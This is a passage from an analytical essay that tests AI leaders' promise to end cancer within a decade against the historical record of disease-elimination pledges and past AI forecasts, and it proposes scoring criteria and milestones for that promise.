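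The estimate of how often such promises succeed depends on which cases it includes. Picking only embarrassing failures or only famous cures would skew it, so it is fairer to choose cases by the promise, regardless of the outcome. The cases here are mostly public commitments to eliminate a disease or reduce it drastically, made by people with the money or authority to try.

### Cancer targets since the 1950s

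In the 1950s the US Congress paid for a programme to test thousands of chemicals against cancer. The programme's first director, Kenneth Endicott, predicted that "the complete cure" was "almost sure to follow", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. By the 1980s scientists had found about 30 drugs that helped treat cancer, especially in children.

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which campaigned for research money, bought full-page newspaper advertisements addressed to President Nixon. The committee quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who thought the country was "so close to a cure" and lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. It proposed conquering cancer by 1976, America's 200th birthday.

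Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later and began what became known as the war on cancer. He was more careful than the campaigners. In *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, Nixon (1971) called biomedical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise" and promised effort and money but no date.

The National Cancer Institute, the government's main cancer research agency, later set measurable targets. In 1986 its director, Vincent DeVita, explained how it would halve the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000. In *The Next Fifteen Years*, he expected less smoking to cut deaths by 15%, more screening by 3%, wider use of the best existing treatments by 10% to 15%, and treatments already in development by 10%. Better diets would have had to account for the rest. His smoking estimate assumed that the share of Americans who smoked would halve by 1990, but it fell only from about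 30% in 1985 to about 25%.

DeVita also correctly predicted that progress would start to show in the death rate in the early 1990s. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues) reports that the rate rose by 0.5% a year until 1991 and then fell by 1% a year for a decade. On those trends, the rate in 2000 was only about 4% lower than in 1980.

In 2003 a later director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In an interview for the institute's website, *2015* (Miller, 2003), he justified the goal by comparing the growth of knowledge to a penny that doubles every day for a month, and by saying that new technologies, including artificial intelligence, had set off a chain reaction of discovery. He did not expect to cure every cancer by 2015, but thought people could live with the remaining ones as they live with diabetes.

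Three months later, the National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003) called this goal "not a promise" and the 1971 hope of a cure "really just a dream". The Cancer Letter (2005) reported that von Eschenbach was using survival rates to show progress, and that researchers wanted him to use mortality instead, because earlier diagnosis can inflate survival rates. The cancer death rate fell by about 17% between 2003 and 2015, but nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

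The American Cancer Society, a charity that funds research, had the more modest aim of halving the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. The rate fell by about half that much, according to The ASCO Post's *American Cancer Society report assesses progress against goals set for nation*.

The latest official target comes from the Cancer Moonshot, which Joe Biden led as vice president from 2016. Its first aim was to make ten years' progress in five, which nobody can verify. As president in 2022, Biden added a measurable goal of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. That requires the rate to fall by 2.7% a year. Siegel and colleagues report that it fell by 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023. At that pace, it would fall by about 32% in 25 years.

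### Why cancer deaths fell

The US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics report 2026*. If the rate had stayed at its peak, 4.8 million more people would have died. Yet annual cancer deaths have nearly doubled since the late 1960s, from about 318,000 to a projected 626,140 in 2026, because the population has grown and aged.

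New cures explain only a small part of the decline. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) uses models to estimate that advances in these three areas prevented 5.94 million deaths from five common cancers. (This exceeds 4.8 million partly because, in the models, lung cancer kills many more people if smoking habits don't change.) Prevention and screening accounted for 80% of the deaths prevented, and reduced smoking alone for 57%. Treatment accounted for 20% overall, but for 75% of the breast cancer deaths prevented.

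These five cancers cause 42% of cancer deaths. The models leave out leukaemias and lymphomas, where drugs have helped a lot, so treatment's share is probably higher for cancer as a whole. Even so, the result weakens Amodei's argument that human science alone is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. Much of the past decline came from people quitting smoking or never starting. US smoking prevalence fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and a fall of that size can't happen again. Amodei's figure of 2% a year is also higher than the recent American rate. At 1.5% a year, a 95% fall in cancer deaths would take about 198 years.

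Melanoma shows how much a breakthrough in treatment can lower a national death rate. The rate had been flat for 25 years when new immunotherapies and targeted drugs arrived in the early 2010s. According to Siegel and colleagues, it then fell by 5.9% a year between 2013 and 2017, but by only 1.2% a year after that. The drugs saved many lives, but the fast decline lasted four years and cut the death rate by about a fifth. To meet Amodei's deadline, death rates across all cancers would have to fall by about 26% a year for ten years.

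### Promises based on a new technology

In June 2000 scientists announced the first draft of the human genome. President Clinton said it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected it to transform medicine completely in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Genome sequencing has since become a basic tool of biology. Doctors use it to diagnose rare diseases and choose drugs for some cancers, and it made the personalised melanoma vaccine possible. But most patients with common conditions such as diabetes or heart disease still receive treatment that doesn't depend on their genes, so Collins was too optimistic about how soon sequencing would transform ordinary care.

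The closest precedent for today's AI promises is IBM's Watson for Oncology. After its Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading New York cancer hospital, on a version that would recommend treatments. An IBM sales representative said it could even find "new approaches" to cancer care. In 2017, STAT News reporters found that the system did not create new knowledge and depended on recommendations that the hospital's doctors had entered.

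Science-Based Medicine, a blog written by doctors, collected Watson's results. Watson agreed with local doctors on 96% of lung cancer cases in Bangalore, but on only 43% of stomach cancer cases at a South Korean hospital. At a Danish hospital, which dropped Watson, they agreed on about 33% of cases. American and Asian doctors treat some cancers differently, and the Danes complained that Watson relied too heavily on American studies. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that Watson could repeat what the doctors already knew.

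Another large cancer hospital, MD Anderson in Houston, started a Watson project, and auditors found that it had mishandled about $62 million. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022. Watson was far weaker than current models, so its failure is weak evidence of what they can do. But some of its problems had little to do with intelligence. For instance, it had trouble reading medical records and often recommended a breast cancer treatment that South Korea's national insurance didn't cover.

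Three other technology companies or founders have made broad promises:

- Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing and the diseases that come with it. The company set no firm deadline. One of its leading drug candidates failed in a trial against the nerve disease ALS that reported in January 2025, and Calico has not brought a drug to market.
- In 2016, Microsoft said it would "solve" cancer within ten years by treating it like a computer virus. That deadline has now passed.
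- Also in 2016, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all disease by the end of the century. Nobody can score this until 2100, and "managing" would let it succeed without cures.

### Promises and treatments that succeeded

In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a ten-year campaign to eradicate smallpox. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, less than a year late. Doctors had had a vaccine since 1796, and the virus had no animal host. The rash made most cases easy to find, so health workers could vaccinate the people around each one.

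Those advantages don't guarantee success. Polio also had effective vaccines when the WHO resolved in 1988 to eradicate it by 2000. Cases have fallen by more than 99%, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Many infected people have no symptoms, so health workers can't find every case.

Research on HIV has led to effective treatment but not to the vaccine that was promised. Scientists identified the virus in 1983, and in 1996 doctors began using combinations of drugs that suppress it. The US death rate from HIV fell by 47% in a single year. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years, but knowing the cause of the disease has still not been enough to produce an effective one.

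Drugs can now cure hepatitis C in the strict sense, by clearing the infection. Scientists identified the virus in 1989, and the first of the drugs that made a short, reliable cure possible went on sale in 2013. A course of 8 to 12 weeks now cures over 95% of patients. Yet about 50 million people still had chronic hepatitis C in 2022, because many had not been diagnosed or could not get the drugs.

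Childhood leukaemia is the best counterexample to pessimism about cancer. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with the most common type lived for five years. About nine in ten do today. Doctors achieved this by testing combinations of existing drugs over several decades, without knowing what caused most cases.

In all of these successes except smallpox, doctors could tell within weeks from a blood or bone marrow test whether a treatment was working. The three viral diseases each had a single known cause, as did COVID-19 when companies designed vaccines against it. Alzheimer's and most mental illness have neither a quick test of whether treatment is working nor a single known cause, and heart disease has several causes that act over decades. Some cancers are more like childhood leukaemia, so they are better candidates for early cures.

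Most of these cures also came without a famous promise that set a deadline, so they don't raise the success rate of such promises. The table lists the promises whose deadlines have passed.

| Promise or target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer | 1976 | US death rate still rising |
| Eradicate smallpox | 1976 | Achieved in October 1977 |
| Halve the US cancer death rate from 1980 | 2000 | Down about 4% |
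| Eradicate polio | 2000 | Cases down over 99%, but not eradicated |
| Develop an AIDS vaccine | 2007 | None |
| Halve the US cancer death rate from 1990 | 2015 | About half the planned fall |
| End suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | US death rate down about 17% from 2003 |
| Transform medicine through genetics | 2020 | Partial |
| "Solve" cancer | 2026 | Not solved |

If smallpox counts as a success despite the delay, one of the nine promises (11%) came true. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%. The size of the misses is more informative. For the three numerical cancer targets, the actual fall was never much more than half the promised one, and in two cases it was far less.

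### From a promising paper to a treatment

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) follows up 101 papers, published in six leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. It reports what had happened to each idea by October 2002.

| Stage reached | Ideas out of 101 |
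|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 |
| In wide use | 1 |

The idea that came into wide use led to ACE inhibitors, a major class of blood pressure drugs. Ideas without a published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely got one later. Ideas from papers with an industry author reached clinical testing about eight times faster, perhaps because companies mostly develop ideas they helped to create.

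The study has important limits. Lovell-Badge (2013), in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*, points out that the team selected papers by searching for words such as "therapy" and "vaccine", which missed discoveries that later led to successful drugs. He wrote for a group that defends animal research, but the criticism is sound. He also found that later approvals raised the count to at least seven licensed treatments, two of them important. The 0.004% in his title comes from a commentary that divided the one big success by all 25,190 papers the team screened. That figure is meaningless as a base rate because the team followed up only 101 of those papers.

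*How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) examined 88 cancer papers from 1999 to 2009 that used words such as "breakthrough". After a median of 15 years, doctors had adopted 17 of the treatments (19%), and eight (9%) had been shown to lengthen life, typically by 2.8 months. The 19% overstates how often early discoveries succeed, because five of the 17 papers appeared less than a year before approval, when success was already likely.

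Successful treatments take a long time to develop. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* describes a 2008 study in which prominent treatments took a median of 24 years to go from the first description of the substance to the first highly cited clinical evidence. The median was about 17 years for treatments that later studies did not contradict.

John Ioannidis, who worked on the 2003 study, suggested in *Materializing research promises* that laboratory scientists may have been at fault for oversimplifying diseases that involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If so, AI might help by handling that complexity better. But he also blamed biased and badly run clinical research, which better laboratory ideas would not fix.

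### How to update a base rate

A base rate is a starting estimate, and new evidence should change it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change, which depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the promise will come true than if it will fail.

Suppose that 10 of 100 promises like Amodei's will come true, in line with the table. Suppose also that AI-originated drugs would start passing phase 2 trials at twice the usual rate in 80% of the cases where the promise comes true (8 of 10) and 20% of those where it fails (18 of 90). If the drugs do start passing at that rate, 8 of the 26 cases with this evidence end in success, so the estimated chance of success rises from 10% to 31%.

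Other impressive evidence would barely change the estimate. AI will probably keep solving famous mathematical problems whether or not it cures cancer. If the chance of it doing so is 95% when the medical promise comes true and 90% when the promise fails, then seeing it solve more of them raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. The percentages in both examples are illustrative, but they show why a drug trial should count for more here than a mathematical proof.

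### Does powerful AI make the record irrelevant?

Supporters of Amodei's forecast can object that none of these cases involved anything like powerful AI. Every earlier campaign depended on a limited number of human researchers, so we might learn little from the record about what millions of AI researchers could do.

That is a serious argument, but most of the earlier optimists also had a reason to think their time was different. Farber pointed to the moon landing, DeVita to molecular biology and von Eschenbach to exponential growth. Von Eschenbach even cited an AI success, a system that found signs of early ovarian cancer in patterns of blood proteins. Other scientists later had trouble reproducing the result, and the test never reached the market. Powerful new tools were a normal part of these earlier promises, so the existence of one today isn't enough on its own to expect a different outcome.

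A better reason to discount the old record would be evidence that AI removes whatever made earlier promises fail. Some failed because scientists misunderstood the disease, and powerful AI might well improve that understanding. Others failed because people went on smoking or health workers couldn't reach every patient. AI would help less with those problems, and it can't remove the years of follow-up that some trials need. So it seems reasonable to give the old record less weight when judging claims about discovery, but almost full weight when judging claims about testing and delivery.

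A simple calculation shows how much this could change the estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives soon enough to make the old record a poor guide. Suppose also that the chance of cutting cancer deaths by 95% by November 2036 is 20% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 10.5%. To get above 50%, someone would have to be about 90% sure that such AI will arrive in time and also think the medical goal is more likely than not once it does. The second belief is very hard to justify, because even on an optimistic schedule, the first approval of a drug designed in early 2027 would come in late 2032.

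A run of AI-originated drugs that went from first idea to approval in five or six years would justify moving further from the base rate. So would an AI system that reliably predicted the results of phase 2 trials before they began. The strongest evidence would be a fall in the overall cancer death rate that matched melanoma's 5.9% a year and lasted longer than four years, but it would come too late to help anyone who has to decide now.

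Predictions of faster progress, such as the claim that AI will accelerate it, have a better record than predictions that diseases will be eliminated. New drugs quickly cut deaths from HIV and melanoma, and genome sequencing sped up much research even though it fell short of the grander goals set for it. A forecast that AI will produce a few more successes of that size needs much less evidence than a forecast that four groups of diseases will disappear by 2036.

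## How accurate have forecasts about AI been, and how can a promise be scored?

Amodei's forecast for medicine depends on powerful AI arriving soon and its effects then spreading quickly. For years people have predicted when both would happen, and some of those predictions can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. Many people who follow AI think forecasters have underestimated how quickly its capabilities would improve and overestimated how quickly it would affect the world.

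### Forecasts of what AI can do

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He didn't say whose code he meant. That October he said the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

For software in general, he was too early. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store code, with activity from AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. At least half of the projects therefore had no visible agent activity in late 2025, since a share above 50% can't double. Programmers can also paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace, but that is unlikely to bring the total to 90%.

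Amodei's dates for powerful AI have slipped a little. In October 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes his prediction from January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". A year later, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) put powerful AI as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further. The 2025 forecast can't be judged wrong until the end of 2027. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrongly predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo.

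*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains some of the most detailed forecasts that anyone can now check. The forecasters, who want to warn people about superhuman AI, graded themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%.

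The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally, instead of averaging by category, gives 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the events forecast for 2027, when AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, became known for his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader could mistake the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. That is impressive, but people still talk about the essay largely because its predictions turned out well.

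Forecasters with less attachment to AI have mostly erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their answers with events on the 38 questions that had outcomes by 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

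The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, whose members include computer scientists, economists and staff of AI companies. In spring 2026 it asked what length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

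A third group, 421 people who answered a survey about AI progress in 2025, made the most accurate forecasts. Most were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
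| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Generalists and academic experts predicted too little progress in AI capability, while company heads and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat too much. Both errors matter for Amodei's medical forecast. Powerful AI may arrive a year or two later than he predicts, but sceptics who put it decades away are relying on the kind of judgement that has recently been least accurate.

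### Forecasts of what AI will change

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known forecast about AI's effect on doctors. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a Toronto conference in 2016. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places, according to the magazine Works in Progress, and vacancy rates for radiologists were at a record high.

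Hinton was closer to the truth about capability. In the Swedish mammography trial, software working with one radiologist on most scans found more cancers than two radiologists without it. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals tend to order more scans when they become quicker and cheaper. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Specialist training takes about five years, so any hospital that followed his advice would have produced no new radiologists from about 2021.

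Amodei's forecast for office jobs cannot be scored yet. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but the forecast period runs until May 2030. Even then the forecast will be hard to score, because he said "could" and did not define an entry-level job. A company might also stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and it is unclear whether that would count as eliminating jobs. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expects hiring of junior staff at large technology firms to stay low, which would fit a much milder version of his claim.

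AI companies' revenue is the clearest case of an effect that came faster than forecast. Even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey expected only about half of what the companies achieved. A developer can sell the same software to millions of customers at once, and each can start using it the same day, but replacing radiologists would require hospitals, insurers and regulators to change how they work. Scientific discoveries are slow to have effects for a similar reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to pay for experiments on an AI's hypothesis unless they have good reason to expect a result.

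In the 2022 tournament, the participants who underestimated AI also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

There is moderately strong evidence that outsiders have underestimated AI's capabilities since 2022. Their forecasts had dates and probabilities, and the misses were large. But the same few years of rapid progress produced all of those misses, so they aren't many separate tests. The evidence that people overestimate AI's effects is weaker. It consists mainly of famous failures, such as Hinton's radiology forecast and IBM's Watson, which people remember because they failed, and revenue is evidence of the opposite. But curing disease is more like radiology than software sales, because a cure has to pass through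 trials and health systems before it changes a death rate.

### How far apart expectations are now

Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff similar questions in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but had very different expectations for 2030.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff who responded |
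|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of their present job | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from entering each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. For comparison, the US economy has usually grown by 2% to 3% a year in recent decades. Sacher and colleagues found that beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap in growth.

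Staff may be better informed, because they use the newest models all day, often for programming, which AI does especially well. But they also chose to work at an AI company, and many own shares in it, so we can't tell from the survey how much of their answer reflects knowledge and how much reflects optimism. The survey also asked only whether AI would be capable of such a discovery, so even if the 91% are right, patients might not benefit until much later.

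The June 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel look far more cautious, but the institute asked about a much more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

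Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 25% if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall. An AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery long before it met this definition of AGI, so both groups could be right.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026.

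### What the panel expects for drugs and disease

In 2025 LEAP panellists estimated what share of spending on recently approved US drugs in 2040 would go to drugs discovered by AI. The median expert said 25%, and the median superforecaster said 45%. The most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50%, while the most pessimistic quarter said 10% or less. A high share would show that drug companies routinely used AI, but it would not show that the drugs cured people, because drugs that are not cures can also sell well.

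The experts also gave an average 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI independently develops new cures for cancer, among many other things. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slowest scenario offered assumed more progress than many forecasters expect. Anyone who expected less would have had no suitable option, which could have pushed the 23% figure upwards.

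In summer 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median expert forecast of 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Some thought AI could help more by reducing poverty.

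The rapid forecast is an 80% fall over 27 years, or about 6% a year. These three diseases have known causes, and two of them already have cures. Amodei expects larger falls in less than a decade for diseases that doctors understand less well.

The experts expect US life expectancy to rise from 79 years now to 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and to 95 if it progresses rapidly. Curing all cancer would add only about three years by standard estimates, since most of the people saved would later die of something else. Reaching 95 would therefore require great progress against several major diseases, but over 74 years. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI might help double the human lifespan to about 150, and he listed this among the gains possible within a decade of powerful AI.

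### What makes a forecast possible to score

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has marked 69 of its own forecasts made since 2018. It counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. How good that record is depends on how bold the forecasts were. The forecasts didn't come with probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident the forecasters were or whether their confidence was justified.

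Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, is even harder to score. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later.

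Professional forecasters avoid many of these arguments by writing resolution criteria, the rules for judging whether a forecast came true. These usually specify what to measure, which source to use, the threshold and the deadline. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a question about driverless taxis' share of US ride-hailing trips specifies which vehicles count.

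Even a carefully worded forecasting question can be ambiguous. On Good Judgment Open, the drug maker Roche posed *As of 30 September 2025, how many novel drug candidates will Insilico* (2025), about how many candidates the company would have announced as entering a "US FDA-registered Phase III clinical trial". The question names a company, a stage and a date. But the main US trial registry belongs to a different agency from the FDA, and it also lists trials in other countries. Insilico's lung drug entered phase 3 a year after the deadline, at Chinese hospitals only. If that trial had started before the deadline, people could reasonably have disagreed about whether it counted.

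Choosing the wrong measure is a worse mistake. The Metaculus question *When will the average survival rate of all cancers exceed 75%?* (2018) had a combined estimate of September 2030 from 93 forecasters in October 2025. In the United States, five-year survival has already reached about 70%. Earlier diagnosis can inflate that figure, so survival could pass 75% while the mortality rate barely changed.

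### The Brier score

Once a forecast has a probability and a clear outcome, anyone can mark it with the Brier score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and Karger, Bastani and colleagues use it in ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. The formula is:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

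Suppose one forecaster is confident and gives every promise a 95% chance of coming true, while another hedges and gives each one 60%.

| What happens | Confident forecaster (95%) | Hedged forecaster (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| One promise comes true | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| One promise fails | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
| Nine of ten come true (average) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Seven of ten come true (average) | 0.27 | 0.22 |
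| One of ten comes true (average) | 0.81 | 0.34 |

The confident forecaster scores better if nine promises in ten come true but worse if only seven do. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. The last row is close to the record of past promises to defeat disease, of which one in nine came true. Someone who gave each of the ten promises in that row a 10% chance would have scored 0.09.

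One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 5% chance does sometimes happen. Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they answer the same questions. Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled and their views about risks by 2100.

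### Turning the cancer promise into a forecast

Amodei's statement that cancer and other diseases "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" has a deadline but no measure, threshold or probability. His own 2024 target was a 95% fall in cancer deaths. A threshold of 90% gives him some benefit of the doubt and leads to this question:

*Will the US death rate from cancer in 2036 be at least 90% lower than in 2026?*

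- *Measure:* deaths per 100,000 people per year, adjusted for age, with cancer as the underlying cause on the death certificate.
- *Source:* the final figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, probably available around the end of 2037.
- *Changes of method:* if the agency changes how it counts, judges compare both years using the same method.

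The test is easier to pass and to check in the United States, a rich country with good records, though Amodei didn't limit his promise to it. The rate there is now roughly 140 deaths per 100,000, so it would have to fall to about 14.

To fall to a tenth of its current level in ten years, the rate would have to drop by about 21% a year (solving (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.1, where r is the yearly fall). It fell by 1.5% a year between 2001 and 2023, and ten more years at that pace would cut it by 14%. That is a reasonable starting forecast, because individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The rule would miss a sudden change of the kind Amodei expects, but someone who predicts such a change should be able to say when it will first show up in the data.

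Amodei would also have to give a probability. If "I think" means 80%, he would score 0.04 if the rate falls by 90% and 0.64 if it doesn't. A sceptic who says 2% would score 0.96 if it does and 0.0004 if it doesn't. Anyone can record a probability today, and a chief executive who declines to give one makes it harder to judge how seriously he means the date.

He could object that his forecast was always conditional on powerful AI. The fair response is to ask him for two probabilities. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful AI will exist by the end of 2027 and, if it does, a 60% chance that cancer deaths will fall by 90% before the deadline. If the goal is out of reach without powerful AI, the whole promise has a 48% chance of coming true. It is slightly more likely to fail than succeed, even though he thinks each step is likely. To settle whether powerful AI exists, judges could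 copy the LEAP panel's method and ask a fixed group of experts to vote.

### Milestones for 2028 and 2031

It should be possible to tell before 2037 whether the promise is on course. If the death rate fell steadily by 21% a year, it would be 37% below its 2026 level by 2028 and 68% below it by 2031. New treatments need time to get through trials, so a fairer test allows for a slow start and looks for earlier signs that they are coming.

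By the end of 2028:

- Treatments that might cure the commonest fatal cancers should already be in human trials. A drug that began them at the end of 2028 and took the median 8.3 years would finish in early 2037, after the deadline. Even the optimistic schedule for a fast-moving cancer would bring approval only in spring 2034.
- AI-originated cancer drugs should be passing phase 2 much more often than the usual 29% for all drugs. If 20 of the first 40 succeeded, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.
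- In at least a few trials, most patients with advanced solid tumours should have gone into complete remission and stayed there for a year.
- Companies should have found the money to test many more drugs. OpenAI puts the cost of developing each approved drug at about $2.6 billion. At that price, one new drug for each of 200 types of cancer would cost $520 billion.

By the end of 2031:

- Large trials should show enormous effects in the biggest killers. Lung cancer causes about a fifth of US cancer deaths, so even if every other cancer disappeared, lung cancer deaths would still have to fall by half. The melanoma vaccine's 42% reduction in the risk of recurrence or death, an excellent result by today's standards, would be far too small if repeated for every cancer.
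- Health services should be preparing to treat nearly everyone. If a treatment prevents 95% of deaths among those who get it, it must reach about 95% of patients to cut total deaths by 90%. If only 80% of patients get it, even a perfect cure falls short.
- The overall death rate should be falling by at least 6% a year, roughly the pace that melanoma managed for four years. If it is still falling by only 1.5%, it would have to fall by about 36% in each of the following five years.

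These milestones matter to different degrees. A low success rate in phase 2 would be discouraging, but one exceptional treatment could make up for it. If no candidate cures for the main cancers were in trials by the end of 2028, the promise would be very hard to keep. Regulators could shorten the schedule by approving a single method for making personalised vaccines and then allowing new versions without separate trials. But trials would still have to show that the first version works, and a supporter who relies on this route should name a date by which they will have done so.

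The claim that AI will accelerate progress should be scored against a lower threshold. If the cancer death rate were falling by 3% a year in 2031, it would be falling twice as fast as it has recently, and at that pace it would halve in about 23 years. This would support the claim if researchers could trace the extra fall to treatments or tests that AI had helped to produce.

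## Do promises about climate, poverty and schooling hold up better?

AI leaders have also promised to help with climate change, poverty and schooling. Researchers can already test parts of these promises, but nobody can know before the 2030s whether the cancer promise has been kept.

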